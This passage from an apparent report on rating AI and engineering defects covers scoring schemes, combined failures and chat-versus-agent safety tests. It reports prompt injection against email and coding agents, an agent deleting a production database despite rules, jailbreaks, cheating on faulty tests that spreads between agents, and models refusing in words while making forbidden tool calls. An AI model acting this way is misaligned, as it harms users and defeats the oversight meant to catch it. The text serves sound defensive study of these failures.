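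Shapira and colleagues ran their tests under unusually harsh conditions. They removed restrictions that OpenClaw has by default and ignored its advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. Their results are therefore useful for judging severity and controllability in a similar setup, but provide almost no evidence about exposure in ordinary use.

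### One weakness in four settings

In this hypothetical example, a model follows 2% of the instructions planted in text it reads, whatever the setting.

| Setting | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Low: a misleading answer | Low: the user has to paste in the planted text | Good: the user reads the answer before acting |
| Web summarizer | Low to moderate: a misleading summary, perhaps with a harmful link | Moderate: anyone can publish a page | Fair: the user reads the summary but not the page |
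| Email assistant that can send | High: private mail goes to a stranger, or a fraudulent request goes out in the user's name | High: anyone with the address can send it text | Poor if it sends without asking, because nobody can reliably recall a message |
| Coding agent with production access | Very high: loss or theft of every customer's data | Moderate: fewer strangers can write to the code and documents it reads | Poor without review, better with separate backups and delayed deletion |

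Exposure is the factor that changes most between the chat and the summarizer, because strangers now supply some of the text. All three factors get worse with the email assistant. Severity rises again with the coding agent, but exposure probably falls unless the agent also reads bug reports from the public.

Suppose the email assistant reads 1,000 planted messages a year and obeys 20 of them, and each incident costs $5,000. The coding agent reads 20 planted texts a year and obeys 0.4 on average, but each incident costs $1 million. The coding agent's expected annual loss is $400,000, four times the email assistant's $100,000, even though it has a fiftieth as many incidents. A team that ranked its products by number of incidents would start with the email assistant, which has the smaller expected loss.

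Invented facts don't depend on strangers, so exposure to them is already high in a chat. Moving to an agent mainly changes their severity and controllability. Overreach hardly exists in the first two settings because the model can do little except write, so a good record in chat is almost no evidence about overreach in an agent.

### How CVSS and Microsoft handle the setting

CVSS, the usual scale for security flaws, splits the rating between two parties. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, the vendor sets a base score. This score covers qualities of the flaw that don't vary between users and assumes a reasonable worst case. Each organisation that uses the product can then set environmental metrics to describe its own safeguards and needs. A score should be labelled with the metrics used, such as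 CVSS-B for base only or CVSS-BE for base and environmental.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device. The flaw's base score is 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that blocks the known attack lowers it to 7.7. If the device also runs only some of the time, the score stays at 7.7.

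The setting lowers the score in these examples because the base score already assumes a bad case. For a chatbot weakness, the score may have to go up instead. FIRST explains that a "reasonable" worst case reflects how people typically deploy a product, so a score assigned when most people used a model for chat could leave out what an agent can reach. An organisation can raise the impact values in the environmental metrics, but someone has to notice that they are too low.

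Even two base scores for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the NVD, the US vulnerability database, gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user. The values behind the scores, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), differ on two points. Microsoft counted a small effect on data integrity, and it judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component. If the NVD had agreed only on the second point, its score would have been 8.6. For an assistant that reads other systems' data, it isn't obvious where the component ends. Version 4.0 of CVSS makes this easier to see by scoring harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately.

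Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a scheme with fewer steps. Microsoft rates prompt injection as Critical if it can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without a click, and as Important if the user has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately.

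Under these rules, the 2024 Copilot flaw would be Important and EchoLeak would be Critical. The chat and the summarizer would normally have only content issues, while the email assistant and the coding agent would both be Critical if they act without a user's click. The ratings therefore reflect the most important change of setting, but a leaked inbox and the loss of a company's whole database would get the same rating.

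Both systems rate what an attacker can do, so they don't cover invented facts or overreach when no attacker is involved. The bug-bounty company Intigriti argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS suits many AI security findings but AI safety findings need context specific to the customer. PocketOS would have needed to rate its agent's mistakes separately, even if it had scored its security flaws carefully.

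### Scoring one weakness twice with OWASP's formula

OWASP has developed a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities. An assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The formulas are:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

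The threat multiplier defaults to 0.97, the value for a flaw with a published demonstration. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

One of OWASP's examples, a difficult prompt injection that gradually shifts an assistant's goal, has a base score of 2.1. Holding that base score fixed shows what the formula gives for two of the settings above. The factor scores are illustrative judgements based on OWASP's definitions.

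| Factor | Web summarizer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 0 | 1 |
| Reach of its tools | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 0 | 1 |
| Varies its behaviour on the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps a memory | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes identity or role | 0 | 0.5 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
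| Changes its own code or instructions | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **1.5** | **7.5** |

With no mitigation, the summarizer scores 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.15 × 0.97 = 3.2, which is low, and the coding agent scores 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 7.8, which is high. If a person had to approve every action and the tools had narrow permissions, the first two factors would fall to 0 and 0.5. The sum would then be 6 and the score 6.7, which is medium.

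A single formula makes it harder to copy a chatbot's rating to an agent without thinking, and it lets an assessor see which factors raised the rating. But the equal weights are hard to justify. Requiring human approval for every action lowers the sum no more than removing long-term memory does, although approval probably prevents far more harm in most agents.

The formula also gives strange results at both ends of the scale. In the coding agent, a flaw with a base score of 0 would still get 7.3, so the result mostly reflects the agent. At the other end, seven of OWASP's ten worked examples come out as critical and none falls below high. In the tool misuse example, the agent's ability to run code and reach internal systems raises the base score to 9.4, and the uplift then counts its access to tools again.

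OWASP warns that the scores rank weaknesses but don't measure the distance between them, so nobody should average them or treat 9.4 and 9.7 as different. The formula nevertheless adds and multiplies such numbers. OWASP recommends relying on the broad severity bands and is developing decision trees that lead to an action instead of a number. For re-rating, the ten separate answers are probably more useful than the total.

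### Objections to the scores

Critics also object to how people use CVSS. Root Evidence (2025), a security vendor, points out that FIRST says the system doesn't measure risk yet recommends it for deciding what to fix first, which is a decision about risk. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD, partly answers this in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, where he says that organisations that rely only on base metrics are using the system incorrectly.

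That defence would be stronger if correct use were common. Rapid7 (2023), another security vendor, wrote that only the base metrics had been used in practice, partly because the optional ones take time and resources that organisations may prefer to spend elsewhere. It also noted that scores depend on how each assessor interprets the definitions, as the EchoLeak scores later showed. FIRST replies that organisations can fill in many environmental values from equipment databases they already keep, and can sometimes update whole networks at once.

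An equipment database works for firewalls, but it is unlikely to list which tokens an agent can find on disk or whether its owner has switched off confirmations. Someone re-rating an agent first needs an inventory of its permissions. Without one, a precise environmental score could be worse than "unknown", because readers would assume somebody had checked.

### Changing the model or changing its permissions

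A developer can lower a rating by making the weakness appear less often or by limiting what happens when it does. These are the main choices:

| Fix | What changes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore planted instructions | Model | Fewer successful injections |
| Train it to check facts and stop at obstacles | Model | Fewer inventions and less overreach |
| Give it a token that covers only the current task | Permissions | Lower severity |
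| Block links and requests to unknown addresses | Permissions | Lower severity, because stolen data can't leave that way |
| Require the owner's approval for irreversible actions | Permissions | Better controllability |
| Delay deletions and keep backups elsewhere | Surrounding system | Better controllability |

Changes to the model help most with accidents. If training cuts the rate of invented account numbers to a tenth, the company makes about a tenth as many wrong payments. They help less against an attacker, who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, someone who sends 500 planted emails is almost certain to succeed at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.2% still leaves a 63% chance. So a large improvement in the model may barely lower the rating for prompt injection in an inbox that anyone can write to.

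When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on the underlying flaw. That advice follows almost directly from the formula, but the incidents support it independently. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. Railway's repairs didn't change the model either. Its *Your AI wants to nuke your database* describes a 48-hour delay on all deletions, work on narrower tokens, and a new connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens instead of ones stored on disk.

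Writing a rule into the agent's instructions doesn't change the model or its permissions. PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive actions and deleted the database anyway. Such a rule may make overreach less common, but it shouldn't count as much of a safeguard as an access token that can't delete anything.

Limited permissions also have drawbacks. An email assistant that can't send is less useful, and people who approve dozens of actions a day will start approving them without reading. It makes sense to make as many actions as possible reversible and require approval only for the rest. Railway's delay gives a customer two days to notice a deletion, but it wouldn't help if an agent had sent a copy of the database to a stranger.

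## Rating defects that are harmless alone and harmful together

PocketOS lost its database because the agent, its token, the cloud provider's interface and the backups all had weaknesses. Each weakness might have deserved a low rating on its own. Defect lists usually give each defect its own line, and raters tend to assume that everything else works.

Defects that are harmless alone can cause harm together in three main ways. An error tolerated in one part can become input that another part uses without checking. One minor flaw can give access to another. Copies of a component can share a flaw and fail together.

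### A tolerated error becomes a trusted input

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had shown −8 feet during the approach. Because of this reading, the autothrottle reduced engine power as it would just before touchdown. The aircraft slowed until its wings could no longer hold it up.

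Boeing and many airlines knew about problems with the altimeter system but did not consider them a safety problem. Crews had always coped, and they mostly didn't report the fault. DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash* quotes the head of the Dutch investigation as saying that the fault had occurred on two of the previous eight landings.

A low rating for the defect was defensible based on the altimeter's display alone, because a pilot who sees −8 feet in mid-air knows the instrument is wrong. But the autothrottle also used that reading. Dekker (2023) notes that the false value came with no failure flag or warning in the cockpit. The autothrottle stopped holding the selected speed, while the autopilot kept following the glide path to the runway.

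The rating relied on crews noticing the problem, but on this flight the symptom looked normal. Air traffic control's instructions led the aircraft to join the glide path from above, a phase in which pilots expect low thrust. The crew also erred by not abandoning the approach at 1,000 feet and by not recovering correctly from the approaching stall.

An altimeter that goes blank and one that shows a wrong height need separate ratings, because other equipment can often detect a missing value but may accept a wrong one.

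### Two minor flaws form a chain

Attackers combine flaws on purpose. According to *BOD 22-01*, a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA to other federal agencies, some of the most devastating attacks have included several flaws rated high, medium or even low. The attacker uses one flaw to get in and others to gain more privileges.

Suppose one flaw lets any outsider open an ordinary account on a company's server, where ordinary users can do very little. A second flaw lets any ordinary user become an administrator, but only trusted staff are supposed to have accounts. On its own, each flaw could reasonably get a medium rating. Together, they let any outsider become an administrator. The combination has the easy access of the first flaw and the harm of the second, so even the higher of the two ratings is too low.

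Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can combine whole AI models in much the same way. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that often complied but lacked skill. The strong model did the difficult but harmless parts, and the weaker model did the rest. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Giving all the steps to a single model barely helped, so most of the gain came from combining the models.

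The models in that experiment are now old, and another model judged the results. Still, the strong model never had to produce anything harmful, so a rating based only on its outputs would have stayed low. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers should keep testing after release because any new model could create new risks. A rating can therefore become outdated because of something another company does.

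Later work found similar combinations among skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined 1,520 skills from a public registry. The 651 that passed inspection individually form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scanner flagged 22% of these pairs for having a forbidden combination of abilities. For example, an agent with one skill that can read files and another that can send data over the network could leak the files. A human check of 200 of the scanner's hits suggested that only about one in five was a real risk, which might mean that about 4% of all pairs are risky.

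Whether harm follows also depends on the model. In one set of tests in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time when the agent had just one of two skills. With both skills, the rate was below 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 but above 90% for DeepSeek-V4. Someone who rated the pair as harmless on the first model would have to rate it again before switching to the second. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, however, compliance with a harmful request was highest with no skills installed, so a flagged pair indicates only what an agent could do.

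### Copies of one component fail together

Engineers often justify a low rating by adding a second safeguard. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But safeguards often share causes of failure, as when Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the active one.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, splits a component's chance of failure, Q, into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. The chance that both safeguards fail is then approximately:

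P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

= 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)²

= 0.0001 + 0.00000081

That is about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the result. Adding the second safeguard makes failure about 10 times rarer instead of 1,000 times rarer. In this model, a third identical copy would hardly help, because the shared cause disables every copy. This assumption can be too pessimistic, since some causes disable only some of the copies, but according to the NRC handbook, the simple model is useful when data are limited.

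A tenth is a realistic share, at least for industrial equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an existing handbook. In the example above, a beta factor of 5% gives a joint failure about once in 20,000 demands, and 20% gives about one in 5,000. The results varied widely between installations, so an average from elsewhere is only a starting point.

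A fault in one copy is also a reason to re-rate the others. When a component in a US nuclear plant turns out to be deficient, NRC analysts adjust the probability that its whole group will fail together. This adjustment often adds substantially to the rated risk.

Using different designs can make safeguards less likely to fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests safeguards that differ in what they measure, their technology or their power source. But separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a newer experiment with twelve AI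 models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as expected for programs that fail independently.

This matters for AI systems because many of the safeguards around a language model are themselves language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged the correctness of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same figure:

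Effective number = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even 1,000 judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Upgrading both an agent and its reviewer could therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

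### How a component fault tree carries failure information

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "no emergency braking", and works back to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. A component fault tree divides this diagram into one piece per component. Each piece lists the failures that can arrive through the component's inputs, start inside it or leave through its outputs. When engineers connect two components, they link the outgoing failures of one to the incoming failures of the other. They can reuse a component's piece in the next product.

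Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021), in *ALFRED*, apply the method to a radio-controlled car with two ultrasonic sensors. The car brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle, so two sensor errors are necessary to defeat the braking. But one battery powers both sensors. The initial fault tree includes this combination:

(battery too low at sensor 1) AND (battery too low at sensor 2)

The two entries refer to the same battery, so the combination reduces to a single failure, "battery too low", which is enough to disable both sensors.

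The sensors' trees leave out the battery, because another car might power the sensors differently. The engineers record this dependency as a separate link, so they can replace a sensor without rewriting the battery's tree. They also assume that any battery failure can cause every sensor failure, which overstates the risk but saves work. An agent and an AI reviewer that run on the same model are like the two sensors, and the shared model is like the battery.

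After a change, engineers have to redo part of the analysis:

1. Update the tree of each changed component.
2. Check its connections, including whether a neighbour now acts on an error it used to ignore.
3. Look for new shared causes, such as a power supply, a set of credentials or an underlying model.
4. Replace any failure rates that depended on the old surroundings.
5. Recombine the pieces and recalculate every unwanted event that the change could affect.

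The method saves time because the internal structure of the other trees can usually stay the same. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021) report in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* that component fault trees helped engineers in two industrial case studies find where a change belonged in the analysis. The trees could also lead one team to ask another about a failure that nobody had examined. In the Amsterdam accident, a useful question would have been how the autothrottle responds to a wrong height reading.

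The same engineers warn that reusing a tree without considering its new surroundings can be very risky. They also warn against copying a component's tree to represent a backup without looking for common causes. Their case studies show that the method is usable in industry, but not how many mistakes it prevents.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

To build a fault tree, someone has to know how each component can fail. This is harder with AI agents because one agent's behaviour can change when it sees what another has done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments involving 20,111 agents from six frontier models.

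Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Its instructions prohibited workarounds and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task, working alone | 7% |
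| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The reviewer protected the code well but did little to stop other agents from cheating.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, no agent with a cheating neighbour did.

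A rating based on single-agent tests can be far too low for a team. If each agent cheats 7% of the time, a developer would expect about one cheat among 16 agents working separately, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the whole team sees it, about 15 of the 16 might cheat in the next round. Given the 69% chance of a first cheat, the expected number in that round is about 10 instead of one. The original rating can be accurate for an agent on its own, but the developer should record that it no longer applies when the agent can see other agents' work.

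A more realistic single-agent test would have revealed part of the problem. When the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. In the networks, cheating neighbours weren't randomly assigned after the first planted cheat, so the gap between 44% and 2% may partly have other causes. The experiments that changed only the cheat's label provide stronger evidence. More agents copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when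 it was labelled "rejected".

The timing of safeguards matters too. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

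### Too many combinations to rate

Nobody can rate every combination of defects. A product with 300 known defects has 44,850 pairs of them and about 4.5 million sets of three. Rating the pairs alone would take more than 22,000 hours at half an hour each. Engineers can avoid most of that work by limiting how parts interact, concentrating on serious harm and testing the assembled system.

Limiting the interfaces between parts removes many of the pairs. If the 300 limitations are divided equally among 10 modules, and no failure can pass from one module to another, only 4,350 pairs remain. Real modules have to exchange something, so it helps to keep the connections few and check what passes through them. For agents, this could mean never giving the same session both a skill that reads private files and one that sends data out. The agent would be less useful, but the two skills could no longer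 combine to leak private data.

Engineers can also start from serious harms and look for chains of failures that lead to them. Earlier US rules did not prevent regulators from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophic accident. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), manufacturers must limit the likelihood of catastrophic two-failure combinations in which either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. The rule doesn't require the same work for combinations that would only cause inconvenience.

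Software can do some of the screening. The scanner Wang and colleagues built checks for ten forbidden combinations of abilities in less than a millisecond per installation. It only needs to check the skills a user has installed, and 20 skills form just 190 pairs. It can still miss a harm that isn't on the list, or a chain in which no two steps look dangerous together.

Testing the assembled system can reveal combinations that nobody predicted. For teams of agents, that means using the same scaffold (the software around each model) as in real use and letting the agents see each other's graded work. Ordinary tests are unlikely to catch a joint failure that happens once in 10,000 demands, so testers can introduce an error deliberately and observe its effects. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated errors to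 check engineers' assumptions about how failures spread. For the aircraft at Amsterdam, such a test would have meant feeding the autothrottle a reading of −8 feet while a crew flew an approach in a simulator. Boeing did test MCAS in a simulator, but those tests did not include the faulty sensor.

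## Testing whether safety results from chat hold for an agent

A developer who turns a chat model into an agent usually has thousands of test results from chat. To know whether they still apply, the developer needs to find out whether the model misbehaves more often as an agent and whether the same misbehaviour does more harm. Comparing failure rates answers only the first question.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models harmful requests along with mock tools, and in some runs a program blocked every forbidden tool call. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the blocking as without it, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. But the share of runs in which personal data leaked into the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with the blocking, depending on the model.

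### The same questions with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tackled the first question by putting the same test items to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models, in their February 2026 versions, were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The items came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias.
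- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
- A sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it.

In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second adds a critic, a copy of the model that reviews the first answer and can prompt one revision. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

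Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe with direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the difference was reliably within 2 percentage points. ReAct and the critic met that standard on average. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, which is one more unsafe answer in every 14.

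The two small differences are less reassuring than they look. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the question itself, and models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. In the other runs, ReAct was effectively a single call with different instructions. The critic's average combines larger gains and losses. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, perhaps because a critic told to look for bias pushes a model towards answering "can't tell".

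### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. When map-reduce split a question, the sub-questions usually left out the options. A worker might get "What happens to swallowed chewing gum?" without the four answers it was supposed to choose between. The last step received the full question and had to turn the workers' free-form answers into a letter. Gringras traced 150 of these runs. Half of the original inputs contained option markers, but at most 4% of the inputs at any worker position did.

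Gringras then had five of the models answer 220 matched questions both with options and without them.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

So changing the format of the question moved the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, with no change to the model. One reason may be that a multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the flattering answer, whereas an open question leaves it to write its own answer. On general knowledge, recognising the right answer is probably easier than recalling it. Some of each gap may also come from the grading, because a program read off the letter for multiple-choice answers and another language model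 graded the open ones.

Format alone can't explain the map-reduce loss, because open-ended questions raised TruthfulQA scores while map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points. A variant that gave every worker the answer options and told it to consider them provides better evidence. Opus 4.6 answered 189 of 200 questions safely with direct use, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the variant. The variant recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

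Running these questions through this scaffold will reproduce the lower score, but the score is poor evidence that the models became less safe. Real agents rarely receive lettered options, but they do receive restrictions, such as "don't contact customers", and a scaffold that drops an answer option when it divides up a task could presumably drop a restriction too.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

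On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, so a team that read only the average would have missed large changes in individual models. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time without map-reduce and 32.2% with it, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. About half of the sets Opus wrote mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted in 18.7% of cases when its sub-questions included such details and in 46.0% when they didn't. The analysis was exploratory, and the questions where those details came up may have been harder to begin with.

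The study has other limits. It covers only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and none of the models could do any damage. It can't separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from that of the wording of its internal prompts. Opus 4.6 also helped to build the test software, although the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points with that model excluded. A higher score also doesn't always mean safer behavior. Map-reduce raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

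### Studies that found a gap

Other researchers have found that good behaviour in chat doesn't carry over to agentic tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. According to Gringras, safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this misbehaviour in agentic tasks, and chat-style tests did not detect it.

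In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tried to reproduce the work on open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model misbehaved in 2.5% of its answers to one set of questions and in 65% of runs of a test called Frame Colleague, for an overall score of 12.8%. The results support the claim that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, at least in some models. The team didn't test whether safety training that works in chat fails in agents, so that claim still rests on the original experiment.

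*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents directly on 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, expanded into 440 variants. Each task requires two to eight harmless imitation tools and has a benign version that shows whether the model can do such work. The harm score gives partial credit for each step completed. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious requests and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and had a harm score of 13.5%.

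The team then took a jailbreak, text that keeps a model from refusing, from earlier work on chatbots and adapted it slightly. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7% and its harm score rose to 68.7%, so a weakness known from chat carried over to the agent. The scaffold's effect was less predictable. ReAct-style prompting raised Claude's refusal rate to 93.2% on plain requests but slightly lowered it on requests with the jailbreak.

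*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, and none behaved safely in more than 60% of them. On average, the agents behaved safely in 68.4% of cases that involved only text and 30.4% of cases with tools. The two groups contain different cases, so these averages are not a direct comparison of chat and agent. Many of the tool cases also test for mistakes that a chat model cannot make. In one, an agent looks up an infection rate and reports it without using a second tool that would have shown the figure was wrong.

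Two studies from 2026 come closer to a fair comparison. Cartagena and Teixeira, whose blocking experiment was part of a larger study of 17,420 runs, checked whether a model that refuses in words also refrains from acting, and found that it often doesn't. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but had also made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The same was true of 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals. Some of these models may have looked at the data before refusing, which is still a problem if looking was forbidden. But every run had tools, so the study doesn't show how the models would have behaved in plain chat.

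In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) supplied that missing baseline for five open-weight models by giving each one 384 harmful requests, once in chat and once with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The tool prompts also named specific tools, so the difference in wording may account for part of the gap.

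This measure counts only changes for the worse, so it leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat but handled safely with tools. A cruder comparison uses the study's overall rates. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse 25% of the requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools. Command R 7B failed to refuse 33% in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11%, mostly because it seldom called a tool. By this comparison, two of the five models got worse with tools and three got better. Failing to refuse isn't the same as doing harm, so these figures don't show that tools made any model safer, but they do show why a paired test has to count changes in both directions.

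### Why the results disagree

Gringras tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and so did Cartagena and Teixeira, so the choice of models explains little of the disagreement. In Gringras's study, ReAct changed the two models' scores by a point or less. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, with a neutral system prompt, the models made forbidden calls in 69% and 79% of the runs with harmful requests.

The tasks differ much more, since Gringras asked models for answers and the other studies mostly asked for actions. A model is unlikely to answer a question differently when a scaffold passes it along intact. But a model with a tool that fetches patient records can misuse that tool, and training that taught the model to say "I can't help with that" may not have covered the tool call.

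The measures differ too. Gringras measured a change from direct use, while Cartagena and Teixeira measured a level, so their 69% doesn't show whether the model does worse than it would in chat. Gupta and colleagues measured changes in only one direction. These results are compatible. A chat score for bias or truthfulness may well hold, on average, in a scaffold that keeps the question whole, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model will make a forbidden tool call.

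None of these studies shows whether the newest models still have this problem. AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench tested models that are several generations old, and Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 only to grade refusals. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models gives a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. The company wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release auditing of misalignment this severe, and it has since added agentic tests aimed at the behaviour.

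### A paired test

A developer who wants to know whether a chat result holds for a particular agent can test for it in five steps.

1. **Fix the configuration.** This means the model version, system prompt, scaffold, internal prompts, tools, permissions and memory. Small differences matter. Changing one paragraph of the system prompt moved GPT-5.2 from avoiding forbidden calls in 16% of runs to avoiding them in 73%. In one of Gringras's experiments, stricter instructions to check for bias cost Mistral Large 2 22 points on BBQ with the same number of calls.
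2. **Run the same items with and without it.** Adding a third version, with the chat wording unchanged but the tools available, helps to separate the effect of the tools from that of the prompt. Running the chat version twice shows how many answers change by chance. The developer should also log what each part of the scaffold receives, because that was how Gringras found the missing options.
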